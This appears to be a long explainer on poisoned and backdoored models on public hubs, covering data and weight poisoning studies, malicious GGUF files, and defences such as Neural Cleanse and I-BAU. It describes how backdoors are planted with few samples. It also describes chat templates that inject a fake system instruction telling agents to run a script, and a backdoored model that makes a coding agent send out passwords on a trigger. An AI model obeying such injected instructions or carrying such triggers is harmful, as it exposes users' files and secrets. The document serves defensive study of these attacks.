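# Clean-data assumptions in defences against poisoned models shared through public hubs

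## Poisoned models, public hubs and what a defence compares against

Model poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by tampering with its training data, its training process or its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Most of the defences discussed here target one result of such tampering, the backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, which is an input feature or situation chosen by the attacker.

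The problem of poisoned models has grown with public hubs, sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where anyone can upload and download finished models. Many methods for finding or removing backdoors need something to compare the model with, most often a set of examples known to contain no poison. A downloader, a person or organisation that gets a finished model from a hub and did not train it, usually has no such set. The remaining protection then depends on what can replace the set.

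### A classifier that fails on one phrase

Suppose a program reads film reviews and labels each one positive or negative. An attacker adds favourable reviews to its training data that all contain the phrase "over three rainy weekends" and are labelled "negative". The trained classifier still labels ordinary reviews well, but it labels almost any review containing that phrase negative. The attacker could instead edit the trained model's weights directly. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) calls the first method data poisoning and the second weight poisoning.

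Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If $f$ is the classifier, $t$ the label that the attacker wants and $\tau(x)$ the review $x$ with the phrase added, then over test reviews $x$ with correct label $y$:

- clean accuracy is the share of all reviews for which $f(x) = y$;
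- attack success rate is the share of reviews with $y \neq t$ for which $f(\tau(x)) = t$.

The restriction to $y \neq t$ is needed because labelling a negative review "negative" is not evidence of a backdoor. Suppose the test set has 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. If the classifier labels 930 correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. If a tester then adds the phrase to the 500 positive reviews and the classifier labels 495 of them negative, the attack success rate is 99%.

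A clean model's attack success rate is not zero, because clean models make mistakes too. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier with 20% of its training examples poisoned, using an inserted sentence as the trigger. It reached a clean accuracy of 92.6% and an attack success rate of 100%. A classifier trained without poison still gave the attacker's label to 3.8% of the same triggered inputs. For another attack, whose triggers are words that already lean towards the target label, the clean classifier gave that label to 41.4% of triggered inputs. Reducing the attack success rate to 40% would therefore be a failure against the inserted sentence, but about as much as a defence could achieve against the second attack.

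A fifth of the training set is far more than an attacker could expect to control in the text that large language models learn from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs much less, and that the number of poisoned documents required barely grows with the size of the model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.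 Clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The study also left open whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

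Some backdoors can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during pretraining lasted through three further stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' runs, and a second way of writing the poisoned documents left a much weaker backdoor. The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between models. In the fine-tuning runs of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted habit was to answer someone called Michael in German. Qwen3-8B learned it from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Gemma-3-4b-it did not learn it even from 15,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones, and when the size of the training set was fixed, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned share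 grew. Clean data therefore does not reliably dilute poison, and a low percentage of poisoned data is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

"Accuracy" also has a looser meaning than usual in these experiments. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and clean accuracy was the share of trigger-free texts in which it did not switch. A model could score 100% on that measure and still write poor text.

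### From base model to end user

A company that trains a base model, a general language model for others to build on, has the training text, the weights and the intermediate versions, but often uploads only the weights. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's download records to show that models with openly available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

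Another developer fine-tunes the base model on 20,000 customer-service conversations. This developer has the conversations, the new weights and a copy of the base model, but has never seen most of the text the base model was trained on. The developer may upload a full set of weights or a LoRA add-on, a small file of weight changes that adapts the base model and can be shared separately.

Someone else then merges this fine-tune with a different one. Merging needs no data. The common methods add up the parents' weights in chosen proportions, as Bin Adil and Aamir explain in *modelDNA* (2026). In the method called task arithmetic the result is

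$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B),$$

where $B$ holds the weights of the shared base model, $W_i$ those of the $i$-th fine-tune, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly that fine-tune counts. Whatever an attacker changed in $W_i$ enters the merged model multiplied by $\lambda_i$, together with everything useful that the fine-tune learned. The person who merges has the weights of both parents and none of the three datasets behind them.

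Using only the merged weights, a repackager then compresses the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Longpre and colleagues attribute over 22% of recent downloads to three groups that mainly convert and compress other people's models. Finally, the user downloads one compressed file. The user has no training data from any stage, and can get the earlier versions only if they are still online and someone recorded which ones they were.

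Real families branch more than this. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants.

Poison can enter at any of these points, and the uploader may be honest. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe an attacker who trains a backdoored model and uploads it, an attacker who plants poison in web pages that someone else's model will later be trained on, and an honest developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data. An uploader's good reputation offers some protection against the first case but very little against the other two.

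The records a user would need to trace a model's ancestry are often incomplete. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found it filled in for fewer than 30% of models. A model's stated origin can also be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir recall the Llama3-V project of 2024, which turned out to be largely a copy of another group's model.

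Estimates conflict on how many models have a model card, the page on which an uploader describes the model. Laufer and colleagues collected the cards and found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a card at over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another. The direct count probably deserves more weight, though it includes cards as short as 11 characters. On average, a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's.

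Weights can fill part of the gap, since a fine-tuned model's weights stay numerically close to its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of 37 well-known base models. In their own small test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models. A correct match identifies the base model at the top of the chain, but not the unrecorded fine-tunes in between or the data used to train any of these models.

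### Three defenders

"Access to clean training data" means having examples that contain no poison and that come from the data the model was trained on. A defender can have data that meets only one of these conditions.

The trainer has a dataset that may be poisoned and has not yet released a model. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the trainer can remove suspicious examples before training or favour reliable ones during it. A clean set here is a portion of the data that someone has checked or just assumes is clean. When poison is rare, an unchecked random sample may well contain none. If 250 of a million examples are poisoned, a random draw of 1,000 contains none of them about 78% of the time. If the attacker has poisoned a fifth of the data, the same draw contains about 200 poisoned examples. The share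 of poisoned examples in a set that a defender assumes to be clean is its contamination rate, which a trainer does not know without checking the set.

The Hugging Face hub had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, by Bin Adil and Aamir's count, and Horwitz and colleagues put its growth in 2025 at more than 100,000 models a month. The hub has the weights of all these models, including many earlier versions, a collection no single downloader is likely to have. It has no training data for most of them, and each task would need its own kind of clean examples, such as reviews for a sentiment classifier, conversations for an assistant or captioned pictures for an image generator. A hub therefore needs checks that run unattended and without data specific to the model. (Harmful code packed into a model file is a separate danger and needs separate checks.) The checks also need a very low false-alarm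 rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about 1,000 clean uploads a month.

The downloader has one finished model, the suspect model, and usually has a particular use for it. This is an advantage over the hub, because one person can spend hours on one file. But the usual assumption of clean data fits the downloader's situation worst. Li and colleagues describe defences that start after training as relying on the weights and a small clean set. Arora and colleagues point out that when a model on a hub turns out to have a backdoor, its training data and procedure are unavailable. The downloader can often collect new examples for the same task, such as recent film reviews. At best these are same-distribution samples, drawn from the distribution of ordinary inputs for the task, though not from the training set. They are free of poison if the downloader wrote or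 checked them, but reviews scraped from the site that the attacker seeded may be poisoned.

### What a defence can compare with

A defence's reference is whatever it assumes is trustworthy and compares with the suspect model. The table lists references from most to least demanding for the defender.

| Reference | What the defender has to trust | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training examples | A known part of the original training set contains no poison | The trainer, after checking |
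| Clean examples from elsewhere | The examples contain no poison and resemble the model's ordinary inputs | The trainer, or a downloader who knows the task well |
| Data the defender writes | Training or testing on this data reaches the hidden behaviour, though the defender does not know the trigger | Anyone able to run or retrain the model |
| Other models | One comparison model is clean, or several models do not share the same backdoor | The hub, or a downloader who finds closely related models |
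| Weights alone | Backdoors leave a mark that the defender knows how to recognise | Anyone with the file |

The examples in the top two rows form a clean reference set, which some papers call the base set. An anchor model is a public model that the defender assumes is clean and compares with the suspect model. Defenders can use any of the five for detection, which judges whether the suspect model is poisoned, or for purification, which changes the model's weights to remove a backdoor while keeping its normal abilities. Some detection methods need prompts that already trigger the backdoor, which the top row does not include. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic in practice.

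A more demanding reference does not guarantee a better result. Arora and colleagues compared their own defence with one that uses clean examples to recognise triggered inputs. Theirs averages the suspect model's weights with those of other models, including some with different backdoors. On one sentiment dataset, averaging did better, with an average attack success rate of 23.1% against 29.4% for the defence using clean examples. On a dataset of questions paired with possible answers, the defence using clean examples did better, with 3.2% against 26.5%. The comparison is rough because one method filters out inputs and the other changes the model's answers.

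The defence in the bottom row uses more information than the row's name suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft set out to detect a backdoor from the model's files alone, but their scanner also uses a short list of generic prompts and searches for signs they had observed in models they backdoored themselves. It therefore compares a model against prior knowledge of backdoors, which an unfamiliar kind of backdoor may not match.

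## What has been found on public hubs and what a downloader can check

Attackers have repeatedly used Hugging Face to spread malware, but in documented cases the malicious content was mostly in the files and settings around the model's weights. Ordinary security tools can check those parts without clean data, but these tools offer almost no protection against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

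### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading one of these models did no damage until a person or program ran a command.

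All five were in GGUF, the usual format for language models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table of settings, then lists the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) and ends with the weights. Düzgün found harm in the chat template, a small program in the settings that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads, and in the space after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the ranges given in the header, so extra data at the end of the file doesn't affect the model.

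An account named Mir2k had appended a Windows program to both of its models. According to a Japanese news item from HeadTopics, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates to make the models begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

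The other account, timdedid, had uploaded three models with no program inside. When a user's message contained a particular phrase, their templates inserted a fake system instruction. The instruction was for any agent (a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer) to download and run a script. Nobody could establish what the script did. These models had a backdoor in the full sense, but the attacker did not need to change any weights to create it, and replacing the template would remove it.

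Accounts differ on whether the first Mir2k uploads contained the program, which matters to anyone who kept an early copy. HeadTopics dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November and, like Düzgün, says the program was there from the start. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, says the first versions were completely clean. The account from the person who examined the files deserves more weight. 黃 also reports 2,807 downloads by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five models.

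Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the count covers only the kinds of harm the scan could detect. Many repositories contain no GGUF file. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* puts the number of public GGUF files, on Hugging Face and elsewhere, in the hundreds of thousands.

The Next Web (2026) reported very different figures from a broader search by Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The company had examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Over 1% of the models were therefore flagged, but a suspicious issue need not be malware, and some flags may be false alarms. The two surveys probably also count different things, since four million is more than the total number of public repositories Düzgün found half a year later.

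### An imitation with 244,000 displayed downloads

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A copycat repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a loader script. On Windows, the script downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The script got its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported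 it.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is good for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no comparable breakdown for the downloads. Their inflation is plausible, but the number of real downloads and the number of people who ran the script are unknown.

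Popularity is faked often enough that a downloader should give it little weight. In late November 2026 the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host demonstrations) and at least 201 model repositories that attackers had set up to spread malware disguised as game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* adds that the linked accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given one another about 340,000 stars. The malware was on another website, and the infection involved no model.

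### What a file scanner can find

Loader scripts, appended programs and chat templates all contain something that a computer can execute or a person can read, so a scanner can search them for known malware, commands that download files, or data where there should be none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence against harmful code in model files. It treats a backdoor in the weights as a separate problem, because the backdoor is a conditional rule that the model has learned, and the file contains no malicious code.

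Scanners can still miss harmful code. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (February 2025) reported on two models that ran malicious code when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it could not properly process their deliberately malformed files. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

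Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes test files with poisoned templates that also passed every automated check then in use. It recommends comparing a model's template with the original developer's. This is practical because templates are short and anyone who knows a little programming can read the differences.

There is no comparable way to read the weights. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, demonstrates the problem using a backdoored open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The security company ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the agent sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server.

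slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the cost of this demonstration at under $50 and reports that the model behaved normally on all other requests. The attack needed only about 43 million trained parameters, equal to 0.6% of the base model. Even these did not offer one obvious place to look. The backdoor was concentrated in the later layers, but zeroing the trained parameters there reduced the rate at which it fired only from 100% to 77%.

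The tool that Düzgün released with the November scan, gguf-radar, can rebuild a GGUF file without hidden data or harmful instructions. That is enough to remove the malware from the Mir2k models, but the rebuild leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's would remain.

### Weight backdoors in the wild

In the attacks on hub users described above, no one traced a backdoor to the weights. News reports can give a different impression, because security companies also use "backdoor" for code that lets an intruder into a computer. The Next Web wrote that JFrog and the security company ReversingLabs had identified models with hidden backdoors in 2024. Help Net Security covered two models that ReversingLabs found, and both had backdoors of this second kind, with code that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine.

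Publicly known backdoors in the weights of hub models come largely from researchers:

- *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a version of a Qwen coding model with a modified first layer. Its creator posted it on Hugging Face openly as a demonstration.
- Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, experimented with five open-weight models of different designs and found that planting malicious behaviour was simple and reliable in all of them. The article's example from the wild, PoisonGPT, was also a demonstration.
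- Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, made a model write insecure code with ten poisoned training examples. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

These experiments show that the attack takes few resources, but not that anyone has used it against people who download from hubs. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one has, because the scan of the whole hub looked at templates and stray data, and a backdoored model can behave normally until someone enters the trigger. Attackers may also have had little reason to backdoor a model while a fake loader script worked. Coding agents could change that, since a backdoor in a model that can run commands gives attackers direct access to files and passwords.

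A backdoor would be easy to hide in a model whose weights have been openly altered. Abliteration, a popular way to stop a model from refusing requests, finds the direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to refusal and subtracts it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in *Ghost Hunt*. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so a downloader who finds a difference can't tell from that alone whether someone added a backdoor along with the advertised change.

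### Checksums and model signing

A downloader who cannot inspect the weights can still check where they came from with two standard tools from software distribution, checksums and digital signatures. A checksum, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

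Model signing combines the two:

1. The publisher calculates the hash $h_i = H(F_i)$ of every file $F_i$ in the release, including the weights, the settings and the chat template.
2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list $M$ and signs the list with the private key, which gives the signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, M)$.
3. The downloader gets the public key from a source the publisher is known to control, preferably outside the repository, and checks that $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, M, s)$ succeeds.
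4. The downloader recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If both checks succeed, someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly these files. A hash without a signature gives less assurance, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash so that they still match.

Neither tool shows anything about how the model was trained. A company that unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents could still give it a valid signature.

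Each check would have had different results in the cases above.

| Case | Scanning the files | Comparing hashes | Checking a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's models | Can find the appended program and the command in the template | Shows that the files changed on 26 November, but the earlier versions already contained the program | Proves little, because Mir2k could have signed every version |
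| Imitation of Privacy Filter | Can find the loader script | Shows no change when the attacker replaces the malware on the outside server | Exposes the imitation if the downloader insists on a signature from OpenAI |
| Backdoored weights, as in the ProjectDiscovery demonstration | Finds nothing | Shows a difference from the original, as for any fine-tune | Identifies the signer, who may be the attacker |

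The tools people use to run models do not always support such checks. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* that the command-line version of Codex can run downloaded open-weight models but cannot compare their weights with a known-good hash. Pillar Security wants developers to sign their chat templates, and Verma and Patel propose in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that hubs enforce signing. Even if every hub did so, an account like Mir2k's could sign its own uploads, so downloaders would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

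### Provenance as a substitute for clean data

Provenance is the record of who made a model, from what and how. Its main advantage is that the downloader can use it without knowing anything about the backdoor. A defence that uses clean examples has to detect or remove hidden behaviour, and may fail on an unfamiliar trigger. Verifying a file from a careful developer rules out tampering between release and download, whatever the trigger. The downloader needs no clean examples and can check the file in minutes.

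*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* argues that businesses can use open-weight models from large developers like Meta and Mistral without seeing the training data, because these companies have a reputation, are subject to regulation, and have enough users for certain flaws to be found. It says this reasoning does not apply to the many small developers whose models few people use.

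Even a large developer's reputation offers little protection against poison that entered a model before release. Origin demonstrates a small backdoored model and lists the original lab's training among the places where a backdoor could hide. Wide use is less likely to reveal a backdoor than an ordinary software fault, because millions of users may never type the trigger. Still, getting poison into a large lab's training text is harder than uploading a file under an invented name. A valid signature on an unmodified model from a known lab is a good reason to trust the model more, but it doesn't prove that the training was clean.

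A signature offers less protection once someone adapts the model. It covers exact files, so every fine-tuned, merged or quantized copy fails the check against the original, including copies made in good faith. The next publisher can sign the new files, but the downloader then has to trust that publisher as well.

A downloader can sometimes avoid the extra trust by repeating the step. Someone with the signed original can quantize it again with the same tool and settings and compare the results, or simply use their own copy. This could cover much of families like Granite 3.1, where most of the direct children are quantized copies. Anyone who has the parents, the method and the proportions can likewise recompute a merge, but an accurate merge of a poisoned parent can still be poisoned. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat, because it requires the training examples and usually the exact software,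 settings and random choices. Even a perfect repetition would reproduce any poison in the examples.

Repeating a step also requires knowing the starting model, and most models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. Some of these are presumably original models. For the others, a re-upload under a new name can break the chain of provenance, even if the previous publisher had signed everything.

The missing records make it hard to measure what share of hub models derive from a few base models. If the share is high, verifying those few base models would secure the first link in many provenance chains. Counts based on declared parents miss undeclared descendants. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) models a wider set of relationships, including fine-tuning, merging, compression and links to datasets, to find uncensored language models on hubs. Comparing weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir do, avoids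 relying on uploaders, but their test was far too small to estimate the share for a whole hub.

Training data is often unavailable too. Longpre and colleagues report shares of downloads, which a few popular models can dominate, so the share of all uploaded models with open data could be quite different. A downloader can search open data for known poison or inspect a sample, but the data becomes a clean reference set only after someone has checked it. If a model has been fine-tuned without a record, even a thorough check of the base model's complete dataset doesn't cover the fine-tuning.

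## How defences use a small set of clean examples

Provenance checks cannot rule out that a model's training was poisoned. A downloader who wants to look for a backdoor directly, or remove one, can start with a set of clean examples for the model's task.

### The case for assuming clean data

Anyone who plans to use a classifier needs correctly labelled examples to measure its accuracy. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that the defender has little more than these examples, the model and some computing power, and may have none of the training data. A defender without the training data can't retrain the model from scratch, so repairing it may be the only option.

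The set can also be small. Several methods have worked with 100 images, and one with about ten. A downloader can label 100 photographs of cars and birds in an hour, or pay someone else to do it, and an attacker who poisoned the original training set cannot tamper with new photographs the downloader takes. The defences use clean examples to see how the model treats ordinary inputs with known correct labels, so new pictures of the same kind can work as well as the original ones.

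The argument works best for a narrow classifier. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of labels, and it is hard to say which 100 conversations would represent its ordinary use.

### Searching for a shortcut to each label

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. It takes large changes to make a clean model classify pictures of every other class as stop signs. If an attacker has planted a backdoor with "stop sign" as its target label, one small patch works on all of them. For each label, the method finds the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to the other classes, then checks whether one label's patch is unusually small.

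A patch has a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image $x$ gives

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta,$$

so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. For each label $t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

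Here $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the suspect model, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model outputs $t$. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. The weight $\lambda$ balances the loss against the mask size, and the search adjusts it so that the patch still makes the model output $t$ on more than 99% of the images.

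Repeating the search for all $N$ labels gives $N$ mask sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ with median $\tilde{s}$. The outlier test calculates an anomaly index for each label:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}_j\, |s_j - \tilde{s}|} .$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 84 and 90. The median is 73.5 and the denominator is about 10.4, so the label with size 12 has an index of 5.9 and is flagged. The next smallest, with size 60, has an index of 1.3 and passes.

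The recovered patch can also help repair the model. The defender stamps it on some of the clean images used in the search, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it unlearns the connection between patch and target.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested Neural Cleanse against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With 5,000 clean images, it reduced the attack success rate to below 9% for five of them. The rate was still 34% for a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture, 47% for another subtle, image-wide pattern, and 83% for an attack that made the model label each class as the next one in the list. The outlier test assumes that most labels have no backdoor, since otherwise small masks would be normal. When seven of the ten labels had their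 own trigger, Neural Cleanse detected none of them.

### Training against the most harmful change

Zeng and colleagues' own method, I-BAU, does not search label by label. It looks for a single change that does the most damage across all the clean examples, and trains the model to withstand it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C}\ H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta, \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big).$$

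The $n$ clean examples are images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The model has weights $\theta$, the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\delta$ is a change of size at most $C$ added to every image.

The inner maximization keeps the weights fixed, starts with $\delta = 0$, and adjusts $\delta$ to raise the average loss. The defender measures this loss by applying $\delta$ to the clean images and comparing the model's predictions with their labels. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's target, the search accepts any change that makes the model wrong. The same $\delta$ must be used for every image because a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation is tailored to one image.

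The outer minimisation step uses the clean examples as training data, adjusting the weights so that the model gives the correct label $y_i$ even with $\delta$ added.

Simply alternating between the two steps gave erratic results over 20 runs. One reason is that the most harmful $\delta$ itself shifts whenever the weights change. I-BAU takes this into account when it calculates the direction in which to move the weights:

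$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta), \theta) = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial \delta\, \partial \theta} .$$

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while $\delta$ stays fixed, and the second is the effect of the resulting shift in $\delta$. The formula for $d\delta/d\theta$ is exact only where the inner search has converged. Computing the inverse takes a lot of time, so I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

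Against the same eight CIFAR-10 attacks, I-BAU reduced attack success rates to between 3% and 18% and lowered clean accuracy by one to six percentage points. A model guessing at random among the ten classes would give the target label 10% of the time, so most of these results are close to complete removal of the backdoor. On average, I-BAU took about seven seconds to bring the success rate of single-target attacks below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes.

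### Newer ways to repair a classifier

Later work has overtaken both methods. Researchers have improved the trigger search and developed detectors based on other signs, and papers on newer repairs often use I-BAU as a baseline. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested it against nine ordinary backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. I-BAU left an average attack success rate of 15.9%, while the paper's own method left 0.5% and reduced clean accuracy only from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, an attack using a blended trigger still succeeded 90% of the time after I-BAU, compared with 0.9% after the new method.

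A logit is the raw score a classifier gives each class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the answer. A trigger works by lifting the target's logit above all the others. Logit-Margin Repulsion makes that lift harder in three stages:

1. It trains the model to get the clean examples wrong until its accuracy is close to chance. The backdoor survives this better than ordinary knowledge does, so the class to which the damaged model gives the highest average log-probability is the suspected target $c$.
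2. It fine-tunes on clean examples from the other classes with a penalty of $\max(0,\ z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j + 3)$, where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The penalty disappears once the best other class leads $c$ by at least 3. A further term keeps the correct class ahead in borderline cases.
3. It removes the connections in the last layer whose weights for class $c$ changed most during the second stage. A short fine-tuning run then restores accuracy on ordinary examples of that class.

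The margin accounts for much of the effect. In a test with a deliberately low learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning on the clean examples left the attack success rate at 92.7%. Adding the penalty with a margin of 1 reduced it to 69.6%, and a margin of 10 reduced it to 4.8%. The method also worked on three backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. But it picks only one suspected target, so in its current form it would probably fail on a model with seven infected labels.

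Small patches are a convenient test, but an attacker could also choose a natural trigger such as a pair of sunglasses. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, built a test from photographs of celebrities with sunglasses, tattoos or masks. Their defence works on activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and its answer. It uses the clean examples to find a typical activation, or prototype, $P_c$ for each class, and the direction $V_c = P_t - P_c$ from that class to the target $t$. Fine-tuning then minimises

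$$L = L_o + \lambda \cos\big(f(x) - P_c,\ V_c\big),$$

where $L_o$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(x)$ is the activation for a clean example of class $c$, and $\lambda$ is 10. The cosine is high when the example lies on the target's side of its own class, so the training pushes examples away from the route a triggered image would take.

For sunglasses, the prototype method reduced the attack success rate from 86.2% to 5.0%, while I-BAU left it at 82.9%. But the prototype method also lowered clean accuracy from 93.3% to 71.7%, which would make many face-recognition systems useless. FT-SAM, another fine-tuning defence, kept clean accuracy at 89.4% but left the attack success rate at 26.0%. The prototype method did much better for tattoos, reducing the attack success rate from 72.1% to 2.4% while clean accuracy rose.

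The basic version of the prototype method uses Neural Cleanse to infer the target label. If it infers the wrong label, the method would push examples away from the wrong class. Amula and colleagues offer a variant that treats each class as the target in turn. The variant gave similar results overall and also handled the attack that relabels each class as the next one, but it takes longer to train when there are many classes.

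### Text models without their original weights

Some repairs for language models mix the suspect model's weights with those of the original base model. Mixing is impossible if a later developer has pruned the network, changed its architecture or trained a smaller copy to imitate it. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) therefore uses only the suspect model and clean examples for its task.

One defence first makes three altered copies of each clean text by splitting words at random places, so that "funny" might become "fu nny". It fine-tunes the suspect model on these texts with their correct labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. It then uses the retrained model as a teacher, training the original suspect model to match the teacher's internal states and attention (the weights that determine which words influence one another) while still giving the correct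 labels.

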